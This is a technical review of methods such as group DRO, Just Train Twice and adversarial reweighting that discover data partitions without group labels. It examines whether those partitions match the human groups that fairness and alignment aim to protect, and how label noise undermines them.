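# Do algorithmically discovered data partitions match the human groups that alignment should protect?

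## What are discovered partitions, and which human groups could they match?

A discovered partition is a division of a dataset into groups that an algorithm computes without group labels. Machine learning researchers use these partitions to find the parts of a dataset on which a model does badly, and then to train a model that does better there. The methods were first developed for image and text classifiers. Similar methods now sort the human judgments that developers use to train language models, often in the hope that the computed groups will correspond to people whom training would otherwise neglect, such as a religious minority or people whose values differ from the majority's. The algorithms don't guarantee this, and the groups could equally well reflect photographic backgrounds, topics or mistakes in the labels.

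The methods exist because high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy within a group. In tests for *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing how models handle realistic changes in their data, an ordinary toxicity classifier judged 92.2% of online comments correctly overall, but only 56.0% in the group of comments where it was least accurate.

Developers could work on that gap directly if every training example had a group label, but often they have no such labels. Labeling can be expensive. For the toxicity task, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just Train Twice* that somebody would have to mark every comment with every demographic identity it mentions. The law can also restrict what developers collect. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) cites the European Union's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, whose restrictions cover data revealing ethnic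 origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership. Developers can try to guess the missing attribute from other information, but *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) warns that such guesses often introduce bias and legal problems of their own. A complete list of groups also may not exist. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) note in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that sensitive attributes can be hard to define, and *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives the example of a pandemic, in which the worst-served group may emerge only after training.

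### How training on the average fails a small group

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. This creates four groups, two large ones in which bird and background match and two small ones in which they don't. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

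Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss $\ell$ (a measure of error) over all $n$ examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Every image has the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the sum. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every image in the two small groups. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinarily trained network had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, with groups weighted by their share of the training data. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the predefined group where it did worst, was 60.0%.

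Such a gap does more damage when the mix of groups changes after training. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows formally that a change in the mix doesn't affect the overall error rate if all groups have the same error rate, and that the overall rate can change more when the spread between the best-served and worst-served groups is larger.

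### Training for the worst group, and across environments

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the overall average with the average loss of the worst group. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups and $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the training examples in group $g$, then

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ L_g(\theta)$$

When the 56 waterbirds on land have the highest loss of any group, they now count as much as the thousands of landbirds on land. This change alone can achieve little, because large networks can memorise their training data. Every group's training loss then falls to nearly zero, and minimising the highest one has little further effect. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which hair colour is the label and gender the spurious feature, Sagawa and colleagues got the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%,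 from ordinary training and from group DRO. When they added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents memorising, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. Average accuracy fell by about two points.

The formula needs $\mathcal{G}$ as an input, and here it came from the researchers, who already knew which feature was spurious. Sagawa and colleagues also tested less exact groups. They withheld the gender label in CelebA and instead supplied "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, for 64 groups in all. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was still 78.9%. Inexact groups can therefore make a classifier more robust, but accuracy is poor evidence of a match, because a method can raise a group's accuracy without having found that group.

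Invariant learning starts from a different thought. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a classifier for cows and camels that has learned to go by green pasture and beige desert. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between cow and grass varies from country to country, while the link between a cow and its shape does not. The countries serve as environments, meaning subsets of the data across which the useful relation between input and label should stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a model $\Phi$ that predicts well and is also the best available in every environment at once:

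$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The second term penalizes the model if multiplying its output by some factor $w$ other than 1 would lower the loss in that environment. A model that relies on grass should be a little more confident in the country where 90% of cows stand on grass, so no single scaling suits both countries and the penalty rises. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

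All of this depends on the spurious correlations varying between environments while the useful relation stays the same, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states. Invariant risk minimization can fail even then. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple example in which it chooses an invariant predictor that does worse on new data.

Discovered partitions supply the missing groups or environments. Some methods collect the examples that a reference model, usually an ordinarily trained one, gets wrong; others search for the split across which a reference model's predictions are least stable. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the training data in half according to how strongly the model's internal features support each example's recorded label, and reports a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds. It forms the split without group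 labels, but uses a validation set with group labels to refit the model's last layer and to choose the final model. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation* finds that much of the field relies on group labels in a similar way. So somebody has usually decided beforehand which groups matter, even when the training is nominally free of group labels.

Language models add another step, because much of their behaviour comes from people's preferences rather than correct labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score $r$, typically so that a rater chooses response A over B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high scores, usually with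 a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The reward model, like the bird classifier, minimises an average. If 80 raters in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting score for A is about 1.4 higher than for B, and training pushes the language model towards A for everybody, including people like the 20 who prefer B. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, accept that such pooling is useful when a system has to settle on one action, but it does not preserve the range of views or how common each one is.

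### What the partition divides

An item of preference data might record a rater in Nairobi comparing two answers to a question about Muslims from a user in Texas. An algorithm could group the item with other questions about religion, which divides the examples. It could also group the rater with others who make similar choices, the user with others who ask similar questions, or the item with others that mention the same people. These are four different partitions, and the Muslims in the question belong to none of the first three unless they are also raters or users.

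The Amazon dataset in *WILDS* partitions product reviews by user, so each reviewer forms a group, and the task is to predict a review's star rating from its text. The ordinary model gets 71.9% of ratings right on average, but only 53.8% for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. Group DRO did not help (53.3% at the same percentile). The model serves these real people badly, but the accuracy figures do not show what, if anything, they have in common.

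Confusion over the unit is easiest to see in CivilComments, the dataset behind the toxicity figures above. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, assembled 1.8 million comments from online forums with toxicity labels. For about 450,000 of them, they asked crowd workers questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" and gave them a list of identities to tick. Comments that mention some identities are toxic far more often than comments overall. For example, 28.4% of comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity and flag harmless comments.

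The version in *WILDS* uses eight identities and splits each into toxic and non-toxic comments, which makes 16 groups, such as non-toxic comments that mention Muslims. The groups overlap, and many comments fall into none of them. According to the documentation, the groups contain comments that mention an identity, whoever wrote them. One sample comment, "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?", carries the Black and LGBTQ labels, but its author is unknown. If a Black commenter complains about parking without mentioning any of the eight identities, the comment belongs to no group.

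Some researchers misread the labels. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (2023) describes them as the gender, race and religion of each comment's author, and *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) treats them as disclosures of personal identity. On either reading, a method that recovered the labeled groups would appear to have found demographic groups of speakers, when it had actually grouped comments by topic. Dividing the same comments by who judged them requires separate data on the raters' identities, which *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) set out to collect.

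CivilComments also shows, more clearly than the lipstick experiment, that a rise in worst-group accuracy proves little. *WILDS* sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, which raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2% even though that division contains no information about identity. Group DRO with groups that also recorded whether a comment mentions Black people reached 70.0%, but the 0.8-point difference is well within the variation between training runs.

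### Four yardsticks for a match

A discovered group can correspond to human groups of at least four kinds, and each calls for different evidence.

Protected groups are those that anti-discrimination law defines by characteristics such as ethnicity, sex or religion. If people have reported which groups they belong to, it is straightforward to check whether a partition matches one. This is harder with the benchmarks, whose groups combine a characteristic with the label the model predicts. In CelebA, the group with the worst accuracy is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. Liu and colleagues' ordinary model classified only 47.2% of blond men correctly, compared with 99.3% of other men. An algorithm that identified the blond men perfectly would find a group the model often misclassifies, but that group would leave out almost every man in the dataset.

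Value groups consist of people who share the convictions behind their judgments, whatever their demographics. Wu and Bodhwani observe that people of similar background still disagree in meaningful ways, and they regard demographic attributes as useful for defining and auditing a population but unsafe as a guide to what its members think. A cluster of raters could thus match a value group closely while having the same mix of ages and ethnicities as the other raters. Checking the match would require independent evidence of what those raters believe, since the choices that produced the cluster cannot also confirm it. A model's overall fit cannot confirm it either. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented case with two groups of equal size, one of which picks an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups reproduces the pooled 50–50 split exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage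 points for each group.

Task domains are kinds of material or work, such as scans from one hospital, computer code, or questions about tax. They are properties of the data, though they may be linked to particular groups of people. On recent satellite images in *WILDS*, a model that identifies land use is right 32.3% of the time for Africa and between 55% and 59% for every other region. Having few training images doesn't fully explain the gap, because Oceania also has few and the model does best there. An algorithm that isolated the African images would have matched a domain. Whether it had also found a group of people who need protection depends on who relies on the resulting maps, and the images don't contain that information.

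The last group to compare with discovered partitions is vulnerable users, for whom a bad answer does unusual harm. Examples are children, people in a mental-health crisis, and people who cannot tell sound medical advice from unsound. Vulnerability may last only one evening, and datasets seldom record it. Methods that search for high error are also poorly suited to finding these users, because ordinary loss functions measure how often or how confidently a model is wrong, not how much harm the error does. A model could be slightly more accurate for people in crisis than for everyone else and still do them the most harm.

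How well a cluster matches depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an algorithm groups together questions about asylum procedure. This cluster matches a task domain almost perfectly. Its users probably come from certain ethnic groups more often than users in general, and many are in a precarious position, but lawyers and students ask the same questions. The users might have no values in common.

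### Precision, recall and enrichment

"More often than in general" needs a number, and three are in common use. Let $D$ be the discovered group, $H$ the human group and $N$ the size of the whole dataset. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|D\cap H|}{|D|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|D\cap H|}{|H|},\qquad \text{enrichment}=\frac{\text{precision}}{|H|/N}$$

Precision is the share of the discovered group that belongs to the human group. Recall is the share of the human group that the discovered group contains. Enrichment compares precision with that of a random draw from the dataset. Liu and colleagues measured how well the error set captured the worst group in four datasets, where the error set is the training examples that their reference model got wrong. Three of the datasets are already described, and the fourth is MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another,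 contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature in MultiNLI is the presence of words such as "never".

| Dataset | Worst group's share of the data | Recall | Precision | Enrichment | Outsiders in the error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 15.9 | 80.9% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 10.4 | 90.6% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 8.7 | 92.2% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 2.2 | 97.8% |

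In the Waterbirds row, the error set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and they appear there at almost 16 times their usual rate. They are still a minority of the set, which has about 257 images. Liu and colleagues' figures for the remaining groups imply that around half of the set consists of waterbirds on water, whose background matches the bird. Someone looking through the set without knowing the groups would probably not describe it as waterbirds on land.

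Enrichment figures are not comparable between human groups of different sizes. If a group makes up 1% of the data, an enrichment of 10 means that nine in ten members of the discovered set are outsiders, and the group is a majority of the set only when enrichment exceeds 50. For women in a dataset that is half women, enrichment cannot exceed 2, and a value of 1.5 already means 75% precision. High recall is also not enough to show a match, since the entire dataset has a recall of 100%.

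Low precision also weakens theoretical guarantees. Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee of accuracy on discovered groups carries over to the predefined ones after subtracting a quantity $\rho$, the largest mismatch between a predefined group and the discovered group that resembles it most. They measure mismatch by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. When the predefined groups do not overlap, $\rho$ is at least one minus the precision for each of them. Their method cuts the data in half, so waterbirds on land can make up at most about 2.3% of either half. Subtracting $\rho$ then lowers the guaranteed accuracy by nearly 98 percentage points, which makes the guarantee useless.

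The trained model still does well, probably largely because of the labelled validation set. In one controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues took the split from two different sources and got worst-group accuracies of 78.9% and 69.0%. After they refitted the last layer on examples with group labels, both versions reached about 90%.

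## Do error-based splits catch minority groups or mislabelled examples?

The error sets in the table above come from Just Train Twice (JTT), a 2021 method by Liu and colleagues that newer methods still use as a baseline. JTT uses a model's mistakes as a substitute for group labels, since a model that relies on the background should fail mainly where the background is misleading. But a correct answer also counts as a mistake when the recorded label is wrong, and the error set doesn't separate these mislabelled examples from the ones with misleading backgrounds.

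### How Just Train Twice works

The developer first trains a reference model $\hat f$ in the ordinary way but stops early, after $T$ passes through the training data. Every training example that this model gets wrong goes into the error set $E$:

$$E=\{(x_i,y_i):\ \hat f(x_i)\neq y_i\}$$

The developer then trains a final model on all the data, counting each member of the error set $\lambda$ times and every other example once:

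$$J(\theta)=\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Without early stopping, the error set could be empty, because a large network that trains long enough memorises even the exceptions. On Waterbirds, the final model did well on its worst group when the reference model had made 40 to 60 passes over the training data, and less well outside that range. Liu and colleagues used 60 passes and a weight of 100 for Waterbirds, one pass and a weight of 50 for CelebA, and two passes and a weight of 6 for the two text datasets. They chose these values using a validation set with group labels, so JTT still depends on group labels indirectly.

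Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI, and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points.

### What the error sets contain

Liu and colleagues report each group's enrichment, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the group sizes. Multiplying a group's enrichment by its share of the data gives its approximate share of the error set.

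| Group | Share of training data | Enrichment | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | | | |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 15.9 | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 7.0 | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 2.4 | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 0.02 | 1% |
| **CelebA** | | | |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 10.4 | 9% |
| Blond women | 14.1% | 5.4 | 76% |
| Everyone else | 85.1% | 0.2 | 14% |

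The rarer label describes both error sets better than the worst group does. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on either background make up 23% of the data and 72% of the error set, while in CelebA, blond people make up 15% of the data and about 85% of the error set. Liu and colleagues suggest that this rarity is why blond women and waterbirds on water appear so often in the error sets, even though the spurious feature predicts the correct label for both. That seems plausible, since a model with little training can do well by favouring the common label, and the CelebA reference model had made only one pass over the training data.

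The worst group in MultiNLI is sentence pairs that contain a negation word and in which neither sentence bears on the truth of the other. The error set is even less selective here. Its recall and enrichment together imply that it contains about 30% of all the training data.

The CivilComments error set has the highest recall of the four but is the least informative. Its worst group is toxic comments that mention Christians, but toxic comments that mention Muslims, women, Black people or any of the other listed identities are overrepresented to almost the same degree, with enrichments between 8.48 and 8.58. Enrichments for non-toxic comments range from 0.03 to 0.09. The reference model evidently classified nearly every comment as non-toxic, so its error set is nearly identical to the set of toxic comments and carries almost no information about identity.

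Liu and colleagues' ordinary model wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless comments that mention Black people, one of the groups the dataset was meant to help. But JTT's error set contained fewer than 1% of such comments in the training data. JTT therefore gave extra weight to toxic comments about every identity and almost none to the harmless comments that a moderation system would wrongly remove.

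### Why a mixed error set still helps

When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the Waterbirds error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so these images were useful even though they seemed not to belong there. When they instead replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only to 86.0%. The method seems to work by changing how much weight each combination of bird and background gets, and the choice of individual images seems to matter little. An image's presence in the error set is therefore weak evidence that the image itself is special.

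They also used the true group labels to build the set that JTT is supposed to approximate, which contains only examples where the spurious correlation fails. Giving these examples extra weight produced a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%. A set that matched the intended groups perfectly therefore did worse than JTT's mixed set, which also corrected for rare labels. Group labels still help when the training method can weight each group separately, as group DRO does, reaching 91.4% and 88.9%.

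### Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO

JTT fixes its error set before the final model starts to learn. Learning from Failure, a method from 2020, trains two models side by side instead. One is deliberately biased: its loss function gives more influence to examples that it already classifies confidently and correctly, which pushes it towards easy shortcuts. If $f_B$ is the probability that this biased model gives to the recorded label and $f_D$ the probability from the other model, each example gets the weight

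$$W=\frac{\log f_B}{\log f_B+\log f_D}$$

If the biased model gives an example's recorded label a probability of 10% and the second model gives it 90%, Learning from Failure gives the example a weight of 0.96. If both models give the label 10%, the weight is only 0.5. In principle this offers some protection against wrong labels, because both models should give them low probabilities, but only until the second model starts to memorise them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Learning from Failure had lower worst-group accuracy than JTT on all four datasets, scoring 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA.

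CVaR DRO, named after the conditional value at risk in finance, does without a reference model. It minimises the average loss over whichever share $\alpha$ of the training examples currently has the highest loss:

$$J(\theta)=\max_{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\quad\text{where } 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\ \ \sum_i q_i=1$$

This quantity is appealing because no group's average training loss can exceed it, even if we don't know what the groups are, as long as each makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. But the guarantee covers every possible subset of that size, including subsets whose members have nothing in common except a high loss.

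Liu and colleagues tracked which examples CVaR DRO emphasised. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the highest-loss fifth of the data, and at some points in training that fifth included as few as 20% of all waterbirds on land. On CelebA the precision was slightly better than JTT's, but the best setting of $\alpha$ was so small that only 13% of blond men received extra weight. CVaR DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. Part of the problem seems to be that the method keeps changing which examples it emphasises. When Liu and colleagues made JTT recompute its error set every 10 passes on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50.

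### What wrong labels do to an error set

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples and two possible labels, and 100 of the examples come from a minority group. The reference model misclassifies 80% of the minority examples but only 1% of the rest. The error set then contains 80 minority examples and 99 others, so the minority makes up about 45% of it.

Now flip 5% of all labels at random and leave the model's predictions as they were. An example is in the error set if the model was wrong and the label is unchanged, or if the model was right and the label has flipped. If $e$ is a group's original error rate and $\eta$ the share of flipped labels, the new error rate is

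$$e'=e(1-\eta)+(1-e)\eta$$

For the minority this is 77%, hardly different from before. For everyone else it rises from 1% to 5.9%, which puts 584 people from the majority into the error set alongside 77 from the minority. The minority's share falls to about 12%. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Labels flipped | Size of error set | Minority members | Minority share | Share with wrong labels |
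|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 179 | 80 | 45% | 0% |
| 5% | 661 | 77 | 12% | 74% |
| 10% | 1,143 | 74 | 6% | 86% |
| 20% | 2,107 | 68 | 3% | 93% |
| 30% | 3,072 | 62 | 2% | 96% |

Recall drops only from 80% to 62% across the whole table, so a researcher who reported recall alone could easily miss what happened. Upweighting makes the problem worse, because with the weight of 100 that Liu and colleagues used on Waterbirds, a 5% error rate would already give the wrong labels in this example nearly twice the total weight of all the correct ones.

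A 5% error rate isn't extreme. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) cites one check that found errors in 30% of a sample from a Google dataset of emotions in text, and another that estimated that up to 37% of the annotations in MS COCO, a widely used image collection, are wrong. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) gives an error rate of about 4% for the species labels in the bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used to make Waterbirds. The rate for the waterbird and landbird labels is probably lower, because mistaking one kind of gull for another doesn't affect them.

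Even the groups used as the standard contain mistakes. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) shows Waterbirds images that are labelled as having a "water" background but mainly depict sand or dense vegetation. If an algorithm puts these with the land images, that sensible decision counts as an error on the benchmark.

### How badly the methods fail

In *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, Oh et al. (2022) flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. With 20% flipped, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 84.6% to 6.0%. Its average accuracy was 13.5%, far worse than guessing, as one would expect if the final model had learned mostly from wrong labels, which the weights in the example suggest. On CelebA, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 24.5%. Learning from Failure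 held up on Waterbirds, but on CelebA its worst-group accuracy fell from 78.8% to 8.0% with only 10% of labels flipped.

Newer methods with the same selection rule have the same weakness. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods, RAD and SELF, that collect a model's errors and then retrain only its last layer. RAD uses a very simple reference model and gives its errors extra weight, much like JTT. SELF retrains on the errors with the highest loss, which are also the most likely to be mislabelled. On Waterbirds, SELF fell from 92.8% with clean labels to 7.6% with 10% of them flipped.

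Stromberg and colleagues also explain why a reference model that resists label noise doesn't solve the problem. Such a model doesn't learn the wrong labels, so its predictions differ from them, and every example where the two differ goes into the error set. A more accurate reference model can therefore produce a noisier partition.

Low accuracy alone does not prove that a method found the wrong groups, because wrong labels also damage training when the groups are known. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the class labels in Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, even though it had the group labels. JTT's worst-group accuracy fell much further, to nearly zero, and the make-up of its error set accounts for the difference well.

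### Repairs

Oh and colleagues proposed selecting examples by the reference model's uncertainty instead of its errors. They measure uncertainty by entropy, where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to label $c$:

$$H(x)=-\sum_c p_c(x)\log p_c(x)$$

This formula doesn't use the recorded label, so flipping the label changes an example's loss but not its entropy, provided the model hasn't memorised the label. In a simplified setting with a linear model, Oh and colleagues prove that wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples than in the data as a whole, but no more common among high-entropy examples.

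The method has trouble with real networks because they memorise labels and can be confidently wrong about a waterbird on land. A confident prediction has low entropy, so the method misses that example. Oh and colleagues therefore train the reference model with a loss that resists noise, penalise overconfidence, and average the predictions of several versions of the network. With 30% of labels flipped, up to 30% of the examples they selected on Waterbirds came from the two small groups, which make up 5% of the data. This is up to about six times the groups' share of the data, but most of the selected examples still came from outside them.

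The uncertainty method was also tested on measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, where the noise comes from differences in laboratory conditions rather than deliberately flipped labels. On one such dataset, the worst group's mean squared error was 0.860 after ordinary training, 1.196 after giving extra weight to high-loss examples, and 0.785 with the uncertainty method. This supports the method's resistance to natural noise, but the groups are drugs and proteins, so it doesn't show whether the method finds groups of people.

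Stromberg and colleagues keep the error set but clean the labels first. They replace each example's label with the majority label among its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. This works if examples of the same class lie close together and most of their labels are right. On Waterbirds with 30% of labels flipped, the cleaning step raised RAD's score from 19.5% to 86.9%. On CelebA, it raised the score from zero to 79.5%.

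That result relied on a representation from a network trained on clean labels. Jo and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with wrong labels throughout training, and the same method reached only 68.9% on Waterbirds. Their own method gives more weight to training examples that resemble validation examples with the same label from the small groups. It measures resemblance using optimal transport, which calculates how far one collection of points is from another. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" gets a low weight because it looks unlike the real waterbirds on land in the validation set.

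| Method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Tested by | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Oh and colleagues | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| JTT | Oh and colleagues | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Learning from Failure | Oh and colleagues | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| SELF | Stromberg and colleagues | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD | Stromberg and colleagues | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
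| Uncertainty | Oh and colleagues | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| RAD with cleaned labels | Stromberg and colleagues | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| RAD with cleaned labels | Jo and colleagues | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Optimal transport | Jo and colleagues | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, ask directly whether an example helps the groups that matter. An influence function estimates how the loss on a target set would change if one training example counted slightly more:

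$$I_i=-\nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

Here $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the example's loss, $\nabla L_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the target set, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the example more weight would raise the target loss. Qiao and colleagues lower the weights of such examples, raise the weights of helpful ones, retrain the last layer and repeat. They focus mostly on the groups with the highest loss. A mislabelled waterbird on land makes the model rely more on the background, so its value is positive and its weight is lowered.

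With clean labels, their worst-group accuracies are 92.9% on Waterbirds, 87.0% on CelebA, 78.5% on MultiNLI and 71.7% on CivilComments, all higher than JTT's from 2021. Flipping up to 40% of the labels in the part of the training data used for reweighting did little harm on Waterbirds, where almost all the mislabelled examples from the small groups ended up with weights near zero.

Influence functions and optimal transport both need a set of examples with correct class and group labels. Later work has largely overcome random label noise on these benchmarks, but the strongest methods require the groups to be specified in advance. They mainly extend a known grouping to unlabelled data rather than discover new groups. Preference data pose a further difficulty, since raters can contradict each other without any of them having made a mistake.

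### When the errors fall on one group

Most of these experiments flip labels at random across the whole dataset. Real errors may be more common for some groups, for instance if annotators misread a dialect they don't speak. Jo and colleagues tested such a case by flipping labels only in the small groups. As the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, the worst-group accuracy of RAD with cleaned labels fell from 88.1% to 7.5% on Waterbirds. The two small groups contain 240 images, so even at the highest rate only about 3% of all training labels were wrong. Optimal transport still reached 78.3%.

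Cleaning by neighbours fails here because most of a minority example's close neighbours may also have wrong labels. Wrong labels can also keep minority examples out of the error set. If a waterbird on land is labelled "landbird", a model that relies on the background predicts that label, so the image never enters the set. Random label errors in the majority fill the set with outsiders, while errors in the minority remove the examples the method is looking for. If 60% of the minority's labels were wrong in the example with 10,000 people, the error set would contain 44 of the 100 minority members, and only 32 of those 44 would have correct labels.

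Label errors spread evenly across the data also harm small groups more than large ones. Adebayo and colleagues randomly flipped labels in datasets on income, employment, health coverage, credit and online comments, then measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. In every dataset, wrong training labels changed calibration more for the smallest demographic group than for the largest, with marked effects from an error rate of only 5%. In a separate test on images, three training methods designed for noisy labels protected the majority group at error rates below about 25%, but the minority group, which made up 30% of the data, remained sensitive even to low rates. Wrong labels in the test data also affect audits, distorting measured performance more for small groups than for large ones.

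### Restricting the search to simple groups

Another defence is to limit which groups the algorithm may find. Random label errors follow no pattern, whereas members of a real group often share features. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) use this difference in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. They call a group computationally identifiable if some function from a chosen family can pick out exactly its members from their features $x$ and label $y$.

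Their method sets two models against each other. A learner $h_\theta$ tries to predict the labels. An adversary $f_\phi$ gives each example a score between 0 and 1 and tries to put high scores where the learner's loss is high:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad \lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}$$

The 1 ensures that every example keeps some weight. A very flexible adversary could learn to single out individual outliers, so keeping it simple is supposed to filter out the noise. In the experiments, a linear adversary, which can only add up weighted features, worked best.

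Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on the Adult (income prediction), LSAC (law school admissions) and COMPAS (reoffending) datasets. They removed race and sex from the training data and used them only for evaluation. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For the worst-served protected group, the method raised AUC from 0.867 to 0.881 on Adult and from 0.790 to 0.798 on LSAC, but lowered it from 0.674 to 0.658 on COMPAS. A related 2018 method, designed to protect every subset above a certain size, scored 0.843 on Adult, 0.638 on LSAC and 0.572 on COMPAS.

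To see whether protected groups could be identified, Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear model to predict race and sex from the remaining features and the label. It predicted race correctly for 90% of people in Adult, 94% in LSAC and 61% in COMPAS, and sex for 84%, 58% and 78% respectively. They link the lack of improvement on COMPAS to the low accuracy for race and to the dataset's unreliable labels. The high figures are harder to interpret, because if 90% of the people in a dataset are white, a model that always predicts "white" is 90% accurate.

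The adversary's weights on Adult are more direct evidence about what it found. Only 23% of people in that dataset have the positive label, which means a high income. The adversary gave high weights to all of them, including those the learner classified correctly. As with JTT on CelebA, much of what the method found was the rare label. Lahoti and colleagues regard this as a useful side effect, and it may well help accuracy. But high earners are not a protected group, and the improvement for the worst-served group doesn't show that the adversary had found that group.

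Restricting the adversary gives only partial protection from wrong labels. Lahoti and colleagues flipped labels at random in the Adult dataset and measured the AUC for women. Their method and the 2018 method performed almost equally until about 20% of labels were wrong, and beyond that the 2018 method got much worse. Their method also declined, probably in part because its adversary receives the recorded label as input. Even a linear function can give high scores to people who are labelled "high income" but have the features of low earners, and these people include both real exceptions and labelling mistakes.

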